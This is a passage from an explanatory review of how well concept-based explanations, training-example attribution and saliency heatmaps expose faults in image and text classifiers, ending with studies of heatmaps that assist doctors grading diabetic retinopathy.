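The vectors can also expose biases in the user's examples. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because the example pictures of chief executives showed suits and ties. A user who tested how much the concept "CEO" affects a model's prediction of some class would then partly be measuring the effect of suits.

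In many of these experiments, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier to separate a concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and mesh, instead of from random pictures. This gives finer distinctions, but a high score then means that the class depends on stripes more than on the other textures. The score could be high even if texture as a whole matters little.

### The caption experiment

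To compare TCAV with a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote one-word captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on versions with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab". With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the right one. A network could learn to recognize the object, the caption or both.

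The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions, where higher accuracy meant that the network had relied more on the object and less on the caption. All four networks relied mainly on the object for cabs, even the one whose training captions were always right. For cucumbers, the networks trained with noisier captions relied more on the object. The TCAV scores for the concepts "image" and "caption" closely followed this pattern.

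To test whether people could learn the same from saliency maps, Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person judged one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise, in six tasks, one for each pairing of the three classes with two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, participants saw four pictures with their maps, then used 10-point scales to rate how important the object and the caption were to the network and a 5-point scale to rate their own confidence.

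Participants used the maps to identify the more important concept correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or picked the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever participants identified the right concept with one kind of map, they failed to do so with the other, so a developer could have reached opposite conclusions by choosing a different method.

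This is good evidence that people can't reliably read such maps, at least for these networks and classes. The participants never saw a TCAV score, so there is no direct evidence here that they do better with TCAV. A bar chart with one bar for the object and one for the caption would surely be easier to read, but the researchers already knew which two concepts to test. A developer with an unfamiliar model would first have to suspect that the captions were affecting its predictions.

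### Comparing a medical model with a doctor's knowledge

Kim and colleagues also examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). Doctors assign a grade by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, or scars from laser treatment. The researchers used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with a medical expert.

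For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, the model was also sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. This was consistent with a known error, since the model often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1.

The scores let her criticize the model in medical terms more directly than a heatmap would have. However, TCAV only measures a model, so acting on her wish would have meant retraining or altering it. The consultation also didn't test whether the scores helped anyone grade more accurately, though Google did test this for heatmaps with a group of eye doctors.

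### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV tests only the concepts that a user thinks to supply. If nobody suspects that a classifier recognizes basketball by the players' shirts, nobody will collect pictures of shirts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues tried to remove this limit with ACE, a method introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). Ghorbani developed it as an intern at Google Brain.

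ACE starts with about 50 pictures of one class. It cuts each picture into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from textures to whole objects. It enlarges every piece to the size the network expects, computes its activations in a late layer and groups pieces with similar activations. It then discards pieces that fit poorly into their group, which removes things that appear in only one or two pictures, such as a patch of grass next to a single police van. Each remaining group serves as the examples of a concept, and TCAV scores that concept's importance to the class.

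Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. For police vans, the lettering on the van mattered to the prediction, but the asphalt under it did not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked, so the network had learned a real pattern in the data, but one that would fail on a photograph of a ball alone.

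They also asked 30 people whether the groups made sense. When participants had to find the odd one out among six pictures, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts labelled by hand. When asked to describe a group in one word, a little over half chose the most common word or a synonym. So the pieces in a group clearly look alike, but people often differ on what to call them, which matters because a user would take away the name from the explanation.

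To test whether the concepts affected the network's classifications, the researchers removed the five most important ones from test pictures. The network then misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right. Removing parts of a picture also damages it, which may explain some of the drop. The researchers also pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 classes, the network still classified more than 80% of these images correctly, and it labeled a patchwork of zebra skin "zebra". This result is stronger evidence, because damage alone would not produce the right class out of 1,000.

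ACE can find only concepts that occupy a patch of the image, so it would miss, for example, the overall brightness of an X-ray or the distance between two objects. It also measures how similar pieces are using a network's own activations, and its simple segmentation can produce pieces that are meaningless or mix several things.

Long lists of concepts are of little use to people. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed 125 people weighted lists of concepts as explanations. With 8 concepts, participants recognized 72% of those present in an image, and with 32 they recognized 57%. Most wanted no more than 32. Even with 8 concepts, they predicted the model's output correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw similar examples instead.

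### Different layers can give different answers

A concept activation vector belongs to one layer, which the user has to choose. Nicolson and colleagues studied the effects of this choice with *Elements*, a set of artificial images of simple shapes whose colour, texture and position they could control. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence when measured in one layer and a negative influence when measured in the next. A linear classifier could detect crosses with over 93% accuracy in both layers, so a poorly learned concept does not explain the conflict.

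They also found a mathematical reason to expect such differences. A step along the "cross" vector in an early layer would always have the same effect as a step along the "cross" vector in a later layer only if the computation between the layers were the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly with every step along the early vector. Neural networks are very unlikely to have this form.

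To see how common the conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues checked in how many layers a concept's score fell on the same side of the average score for random concepts. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on *Elements* and 0.87 on a set of ImageNet concepts and classes. But 23% of the *Elements* results and 14% of the ImageNet results were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest.

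The simplest remedy is to test several layers and report all the results. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, so both answers may be correct for their own layer, but this doesn't help a developer who wants a single answer about the model. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) proposes another way to compute the vectors, which typically makes them more consistent between layers but doesn't remove the differences.

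### Concepts that come together

Concepts that often occur together in the data can be hard to separate in the network. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on images in which colour and shape were unrelated, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. Both had to recognize striped triangles. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" had a high score too, because its vector had become similar to the one for "triangle".

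The researchers consider the score for "red" misleading because the network recognized all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour. This shows that the network didn't need red, but it doesn't quite prove that the network ignored red, which was good evidence for a triangle in that data. Recolouring the triangles and recording the change in the output would test this more directly.

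Conditional Expectations Shapley has a similar problem with correlated features. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes how a concept's score absorbs the contributions of the concepts correlated with it. Nicolson and colleagues advise users to compare the vectors of related concepts and to remember that entanglement may explain a high score. A lender, for example, would check whether the vectors for "high income" and "long credit history" are nearly the same before drawing conclusions about either concept.

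Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that the linear classifier can also distort a vector because it is trained to separate two groups of pictures, and the best direction for that may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose one neuron responds to stripes and to background clutter, while another responds only to clutter. Adding stripes changes only the first neuron, so the true direction is (1, 0). But a classifier can detect stripes best by subtracting the clutter, which gives the direction (1, −1). If the gradient of the class score is (1, 2), moving in the true direction raises the score at a rate of 1, while moving in the classifier's direction lowers it at a rate of 1 (before scaling the vector's length), so TCAV would report the wrong sign.

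Their remedy is to subtract the average activations of the pictures without the concept from the average of those with it. In the example, the clutter averages out and leaves (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues tested this by adding known concepts to images, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin cancer, to measure how each concept changed the activations. On all three of their datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector. However, this method does not solve the problem of the red triangles, because if the pictures of red things contain more triangles than the others do, the difference of averages will include triangles.

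### The choice of examples

The vector also depends on which pictures represent the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues learned vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", from two collections of labelled photographs, using the same network both times. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for each concept was only about 0.08, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles, although both sets of vectors detected their concepts well. Two vectors this different may still produce similar TCAV scores, but a user has no reason to assume they will.

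Dogs appear in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other. Classifiers trained on different collections may rely on different surroundings to recognize the same thing, which is the kind of distortion Pahde and colleagues describe. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using concept pictures that resemble the model's training data.

The choice of pictures without the concept also affects how well a vector can be learned. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognize melanoma and tried to learn vectors for signs that skin doctors use, such as irregular streaks. With random pictures for comparison, the linear classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. With skin lesions that lacked the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. Classifiers for irrelevant objects, such as a ruler beside the lesion, were 80% to 90% accurate. TCAV may therefore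 be more reliable for finding an obvious spurious correlation than for checking subtle medical signs.

The significance test does not detect poorly chosen examples. It changes the random pictures from run to run but keeps the same concept pictures, so a vector labeled "CEO" that actually represents suits will pass every time if suits matter to the class.

### Scores that change from run to run

The scores vary with the choice of random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same analysis might give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that the variance of the vector is inversely proportional to the number of random pictures, so using ten times as many reduces it to a tenth. Experiments with images, text, tables and combined image-text models confirmed this, but in most of them the variance of the TCAV score hardly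 fell.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to the yes-or-no count. Suppose stripes have no effect on the score for a particular photograph, so the true value of S is zero. With 100 random pictures, the estimate might be +0.01 in one run and −0.01 in the next. With 10,000 pictures, the estimates might be +0.001 and −0.001, which are ten times closer to zero, but the photograph still counts as 1 in one run and 0 in the other. They therefore recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores.

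In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue for changing the count instead. They learn one vector from all the pictures, divide each S by its standard error (the typical size of its random fluctuation) and use the normal distribution to convert the result into a number between 0 and 1. A photograph whose S is a tenth of a standard error above zero then counts as 0.54 instead of 1, and one three standard errors above zero counts as 0.999. They calculate that a gentler setting, chosen to match the average over several runs, gives about a third less variance than the averaging method. The two recommendations are compatible, since averaging over runs helps mainly when the count is yes or no.

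The smoother score still doesn't measure the size of a concept's effect. As the number of images grows, the standard error shrinks, and even a tiny positive effect gives a score of nearly 1. Schnoor and colleagues interpret their score as the probability that the concept raises the class score. To find out by how much, a developer has to look at the values of S or add the concept to some images and measure how the output changes.

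## Whether explanations reveal a faulty model

A model can be right for the wrong reasons, for example by recognizing a hospital's tag on an X-ray instead of the disease. It may still score well on test images, because these often have the same tags. Developers hope that explanations will reveal such faults before the model is used. To test this, researchers build known faults into models. Been Kim of Google co-wrote two such studies on images, and a team at Google Research did a third on text.

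### Four planted faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) divides faults into three classes: faults in the data, such as spurious correlations and wrong labels; faults in the model, such as weights that a programming error has reset to random values; and faults at test time, when the model receives inputs unlike its training data. The researchers introduced these four faults deliberately and compared 15 attribution methods.

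To create the spurious correlation, the researchers pasted birds onto a sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. It gave the matching label to 97% of skies and forests without any animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. A faithful map would highlight the background, so they compared each map with an ideal one that gave all the importance to the background, using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomization tests. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, where 1 means identical. The other two, a squared version of SmoothGrad and one based on variance, scored below 0.08, although variants of this kind had done best when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second standard, but this was a weaker test because the researchers built the standard from each method's own map of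 the empty background.

The maps were little use for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map from a network that had learned the same image with its correct label. The similarity between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a bird occupies the same part of the picture whatever its label.

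As in the earlier randomization tests, resetting the weights hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation and its relatives. To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers computed maps of a clothing picture for a network trained on clothing and for one trained on handwritten digits. The plain gradient maps looked fairly similar, with an SSIM of 0.70, although their pixel rankings were unrelated. Someone looking at the second map could easily miss that the network had not been trained on clothing.

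### What people testing a dog classifier relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and a saliency map for each. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model had learned ten breeds that each appeared against their own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

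Participants firmly rejected the models with random training labels, a reset top layer or unfamiliar breeds. They usually said this was because the predicted breeds were wrong, not because the maps looked odd. The model with planted backgrounds was harder to judge, because it would normally name the breed correctly when the background matched. Its median rating was 2 with plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants said the maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the average rating was 3.05 for this model and 2.81 for the sound one, so those maps weren't useful for detecting the fault.

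The study had no group without maps, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed to participants' doubts. Participants could have noticed from the photographs alone that every beagle was in a canyon. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may rely less on the predicted labels when they know less about the subject than they do about dogs.

### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

Looking directly at the training data may help if the fault lies there. Training-example attribution ranks training items by how much they influenced a particular prediction, whereas Google Cloud's nearest-neighbour examples may not have influenced it.

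Google researchers introduced one such method, TracIn, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Every training step changes the model's weights, which changes the loss on the image whose prediction the user wants to explain. In its ideal form, TracIn scores a training example by adding up these changes over all the steps that used it. If each step uses one example, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the loss on that image, much as Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the change in the output.

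Measuring the change at every step would mean replaying the whole training process. The practical version instead uses checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ × ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the example to explain, ℓ is the loss, wₜ is the model's weights at checkpoint t, and ηₜ is the training step size. The gradients are with respect to the weights, not the pixels. Suppose a model has two weights and one checkpoint, the step size is 0.1, and the test image's gradient is (1, 3). A training image with the gradient (2, 1) scores 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so a training step on it lowers the test image's loss by about 0.5. One with the gradient (2, −1) scores −0.1, so a step on it raises the loss by about 0.1. Pruthi and colleagues call training examples that lower the loss proponents and those that raise it opponents.

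TracIn can also find wrong labels, by measuring each training image's influence on itself. A mislabelled image tends to be an outlier that strongly reduces its own loss. To test this, Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 a wrong but believable label. TracIn ranked more than 80% of these images in its top fifth, while two earlier methods each ranked less than 50% that high. One of those methods, influence functions, estimates how retraining without one example would change the loss. Pruthi and colleagues object that when the data contain two near-identical examples, leaving out one may change nothing, even if the pair is important.

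In a text example, a model correctly classified an encyclopedia article about the Spanish president Manuel Azaña as being about an office holder. The strongest opponents, meaning the training articles that counted most against this classification, were about artists with links to politics, including a pop singer who was also a politician. This helps a developer see which training articles could lead the model to confuse office holders with artists.

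TracIn's rankings also have weaknesses. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats the criticism that examples with unusually large gradients score too high. Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from some of their lists for a similar reason. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the ideal version of TracIn unrealistic because practical training uses many examples in each step. Barez and colleagues warn that using only some checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoint affected the rankings in the CIFAR-10 test, where an early one put more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top and a later one put more trucks there.

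### Known and unknown faults

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can test for it, but the problem is much harder to find if the developer has never thought of the tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted three signals in the images: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each signal marked one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

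To check that a model relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images from other classes and counted how many the model assigned to the class it marked. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of the images switched to that class and sound if fewer than 10% did. They then tested feature attributions, concept activation vectors and training-example attribution. They used influence functions for training-example attribution. The rankings these produced correlated at 0.76 with TracIn's, so TracIn would probably have given broadly similar results.

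When the test image contained the tag, the attribution maps highlighted it for the sound models as well as the faulty ones. The table shows how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
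| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

In the dog photographs, a highlighted tag is almost no evidence that the model uses it. The researchers also added the tag to other images and counted how many predictions changed, which is far more informative and needs no explanation method. The maps failed to reveal the blurred background even when it was in the image. On hand X-rays, none of them scored above 0.21 for the faulty model.

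To imitate a developer who doesn't suspect the tag, the researchers produced explanation maps for images without it. They compared the maps from faulty and sound models and concluded that the maps gave no reliable warning. The evidence is less clear than that conclusion suggests. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. Even so, a developer usually has only one of the two models, and an unusual map of an untagged hand would hardly suggest a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation in this situation.

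TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but it had trouble detecting the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. ACE, which finds concepts automatically, is unlikely to solve this problem, because its first step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

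Training-example attribution also depended on the image the user chose. When the model was faulty, a larger share of the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray had tags. A user who started from an untagged X-ray would have no reason to look for tags. The top-ranked images also came from the correct class more often when the model was faulty, which could make that model look better than the sound one.

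The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. This time, some participants saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
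|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, so they seem to have raised some doubt. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop a company from releasing the model.

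### Shortcuts in text

With text, researchers can plant faults that have a more complicated structure. A model that classifies film reviews may learn to rely on "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest. Because "3" alone wouldn't have this effect, an explanation has to pick out several words together. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up words into training texts to create three kinds of shortcut. A single word determined the label in the first, the presence of two words together in the second, and the order of two words in the third.

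They trained two kinds of model, an LSTM, which is an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and BERT, a language model from Google. The models were almost 100% accurate on texts whose labels followed the shortcut, while models without the shortcut training were right only half the time. The made-up words were therefore the correct answer for any attribution method. The researchers measured what share of these words each method ranked at the top, looking at the first place for one-word shortcuts and the first two places for the others. These are the results for short film reviews:

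| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
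| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient length was the best method for finding BERT's shortcuts but the worst for finding the LSTM's two-word shortcuts. Methods that found the simplest shortcut also did not reliably find the others. Multiplying the gradient by the input always found the LSTM's one-word shortcut, but on longer reviews it found only 35% of the words in the context shortcut. A score near 0.50 can mean that a method finds one word of a pair and misses the other. In one such case, on comments labelled for toxicity, a developer would on average have had to read down to the 13th word of the ranking to find both.

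Small choices in the calculation also had large effects. A word's gradient has many components, which must be reduced to one number. Using the average of the components instead of the gradient's length cut the scores on BERT from 0.87–1.00 to 0.34–0.46. Positive and negative components cancel in an average, so the gradient (3, −3) averages zero although its length is about 4.2. Sundararajan and colleagues had used a baseline of zeros when applying Integrated Gradients to text, but a placeholder word worked much better for BERT's one-word shortcut. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

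Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once and tested only English texts with two possible labels, so their ranking of explanation methods may not apply to other models. Their procedure is probably more useful than the ranking, because a developer who suspects a certain kind of shortcut can plant one like it in the data, train the model again and see which method finds it.

### Why some shortcuts come to light

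Explanations have exposed real shortcuts, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier and the doctors' marks in Google's lung cancer project. LIME showed that an image classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them, and heatmaps showed that another model recognized aeroplanes by the border of the image. According to Adebayo and colleagues, explanations have often worked when researchers already knew or suspected the shortcut, but have worked less well when they did not expect it.

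The lung cancer case suggests that a general suspicion can be enough, since the team began with only a result that seemed too good. The marks were so common that anyone who explained a few positive training images would have seen them. The 2022 experiment removed this advantage by explaining only images without the signal. The marks were also visible and confined to one spot, whereas a blurred background or a difference between two scanners would be much harder to notice on a heatmap.

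These successes don't show how often explanations miss a fault, because nobody can report a shortcut that nobody has found. Researchers can count the misses by planting faults themselves, but *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions that such evaluations might not transfer to real situations. It proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. False alarms reappeared in the 2026 watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues.

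*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) combines the two kinds of attribution. The method first finds the training images that most influenced a prediction, then computes a saliency map for each one to show which part of it was influential. If a training photograph contains a person and a dog, the map highlights whichever of the two appears in the test image. To rank the training images, the method compares the directions of the gradients and ignores their lengths, so an outlier with a very large gradient doesn't dominate the list as it can with TracIn.

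Bacha and George report that their method reveals shortcuts based on small image patches that conventional attribution methods miss. A developer could see the same irrelevant patch in several training images, which is stronger evidence than one highlighted patch in a test image. But the developer must still start with a prediction that the patch affected and recognize that the patch has nothing to do with the task.

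## Heatmaps for doctors grading diabetic eye disease

An explanation that helps a developer find a fault may be of little use to a doctor, who has to decide about one patient at a time. Kim and colleagues had used concept scores to examine a model that grades diabetic retinopathy. In a Google study of the same disease, *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked ten ophthalmologists to grade photographs of the retina and measured whether a model's predictions and heatmaps improved their grades.

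### The reader study

The study used 1,796 images from 1,612 patients with diabetes. The readers were five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow. According to Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019), about 70% of the images showed no retinopathy, which is typical of people with diabetes.

The highest of the five grades of retinopathy is proliferative disease, in which abnormal new blood vessels grow. An eye with only microaneurysms is graded mild, and one with further signs, such as small haemorrhages, is graded at least moderate. The researchers compared each assigned grade with a reference grade that specialists had settled by discussing their disagreements.

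Readers graded images in three conditions. In the first, they saw only the photograph. In the "grades only" condition, they also saw a bar chart of the model's scores for the five grades. In the "grades plus heatmap" condition, the software added an Integrated Gradients map of the pixels that contributed most to the prediction. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Biswas, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software turned the photograph grey and laid the map over it in translucent green. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* adds that readers could switch the assistance on and off.

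The table gives average results for detecting moderate or worse disease, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Sensitivity is the share of images with such disease that readers recognized, and specificity is the share of the other images that they correctly graded as less than moderate.

| | Unassisted | Grades only | Grades plus heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) |
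| Specificity | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

Most of the gain came from the model's grades. Out of 100 images with moderate or worse disease, doctors missed about 21 without help, 12 or 13 with the grades, and 11 with both the grades and the heatmap. At the study's average rates, a clinic reading 1,000 images, 200 of them with such disease, would catch about two more cases and raise about five more false alarms by adding the heatmap to the grades. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither difference is certain.

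The heatmaps had a clearer effect on accuracy, which Sayres and colleagues measured as how often doctors' grades exactly matched the reference on the five-grade scale. Showing doctors the model's grades with a heatmap raised accuracy for patients with retinopathy (P < 0.001) but lowered it for patients without it (P = 0.006). In most cases, showing the grades with a heatmap was only as effective as showing the grades alone.

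The loss hardly shows in the specificity figures, perhaps because they use moderate disease as the threshold. A reader who grades a healthy eye as "mild" is wrong on the five-grade scale but still places the eye below that threshold. Under common screening guidelines, that patient would not go to a specialist. The error is therefore less serious than a missed haemorrhage, though it can affect many more people when most patients are healthy.

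In an earlier analysis of the experiment, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) reported that readers chose the exact grade for 47.5% of images of diseased eyes without help, 56.9% with the model's grades and 61.5% with grades plus a heatmap. The model alone scored 57.5%. The heatmap was most useful when the model was uncertain about a diseased eye, when the photograph was poor, and when proliferative disease came with signs that readers often overlooked, such as laser treatment scars.

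The benefit of assistance also depended on the doctor's training. Without help, general ophthalmologists were significantly less accurate than the model and retina specialists were about as accurate, according to Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy*. With help, the general ophthalmologists matched the model and the specialists began to exceed it, presumably because they were better at noticing when it was wrong.

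Readers became more confident with each added aid, Ophthalmology Times reports. This is a little worrying for the heatmap, because it made them less accurate on healthy eyes. Each aid also increased reading time, whether or not the eye was diseased. Nale (2018), reporting on a version of the study with nine readers, put the increase at 10 to 30 seconds per image, or roughly three to eight hours per 1,000 images. Reading times fell during the experiment in every condition, most sharply with heatmaps, so some of the extra time was probably due to unfamiliarity.

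### Why a heatmap might mislead on a healthy eye

*Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Sayres and colleagues observed that heatmaps could cause readers to grade healthy eyes as diseased, but that this effect diminished as the readers learned to use the maps.

One possible cause is that a heatmap always highlights something. In a diseased eye it can point to a haemorrhage, but a healthy eye has no such spot, because "no disease" describes the whole retina. Integrated Gradients still assigns a number to every pixel, some higher than others. If the highest attribution is 0.05 in a diseased eye and 0.002 in a healthy one, and the software scales the colours separately for each image, the brightest spots will look equally green. A doctor who has just seen green on several real lesions may then mistake a harmless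 feature of the healthy eye for a microaneurysm.

This is conjecture, although it fits both the direction of the errors and the improvement with practice. A 2026 system described in *MultiRetNet* offers a little support, though it uses a different heatmap method and a different kind of eye scan. Its heatmaps concentrate on the centre of the retina when there is swelling there and spread more evenly when there is none. The paper suggests that the model checks whether the retinal layers are intact. That would be a sensible way to rule out swelling, but the resulting heatmap gives a doctor no particular place to look.

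Another possibility is that readers who spend longer on a healthy eye find more to worry about, with or without green marks. Researchers could separate these causes by showing readers the same healthy eyes with real heatmaps, with randomly placed marks and with no marks.

If the conjecture is right, the accompanying explanation may lead the doctor to overrule a model that correctly favours "no disease", which is not over-reliance in the usual sense.

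Google announced the study in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), which covered only the benefits. It described the scores and heatmaps together and reported a significant increase in accuracy and confidence, but didn't mention the lower accuracy for patients without the disease. Both of its worked examples compared unassisted readers with readers who saw only the grades, so neither is evidence for heatmaps.

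One of those examples suggests a better way to prevent over-reliance. A panel of specialists had graded an eye as moderate, but the model gave its highest score to "no disease". Two of the three doctors who read the image without help also saw no disease. All three who saw the model's scores chose "moderate", so they were not just accepting the model's top-scoring grade. Sayres and Krause think that the smaller score for moderate disease prompted the doctors to look more carefully. Google chose the example, and it involves only six readings, but a bar chart showing the model's uncertainty is easy to produce and understand.

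### Marks only for positive predictions

A later Spanish screening system, NaIA-RD, shows doctors heatmaps only for eyes in which the model detects more than mild retinopathy. The University Hospital of Navarre introduced it in July 2020 to help four general practitioners decide which patients to refer to an ophthalmologist. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software computes Integrated Gradients in 20 steps, groups the highlighted pixels into clusters and draws a circle around each cluster. The circles usually surround signs such as haemorrhages.

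Citing the study by Sayres and colleagues, Pinto and colleagues write that heatmaps can make readers more accurate and confident but also slower, so software should show them only for positive predictions. They don't give the lower accuracy on healthy eyes as a reason, but their design should reduce that problem too, since a healthy eye that the model classifies correctly gets no misleading marks.

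The rule can't help when the model is wrong. A healthy eye that the model flags will still have circles, and these may make the false alarm more convincing. If the model misses a haemorrhage, the lack of circles may reassure the doctor. On 474 eyes graded by ophthalmologists, the model detected 91.6% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 95.2% of the rest, so both kinds of error will occur in a large programme.

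Pinto and colleagues checked 122 screening decisions, made by the general practitioners before NaIA-RD existed, against the majority view of three ophthalmologists. The practitioners had referred only 43.2% of the patients who needed a referral, while NaIA-RD would have referred 93.6%. Only 30 patients needed one, so the practitioners' true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 63%.

Pinto and colleagues compared 19,828 patients screened before the system was introduced with 22,962 screened afterwards. The system made three of the four practitioners more sensitive to disease. The comparison can't show how much the circles contributed, because the practitioners also received a recommendation, a contrast-enhanced photograph and a worklist they could sort by risk.

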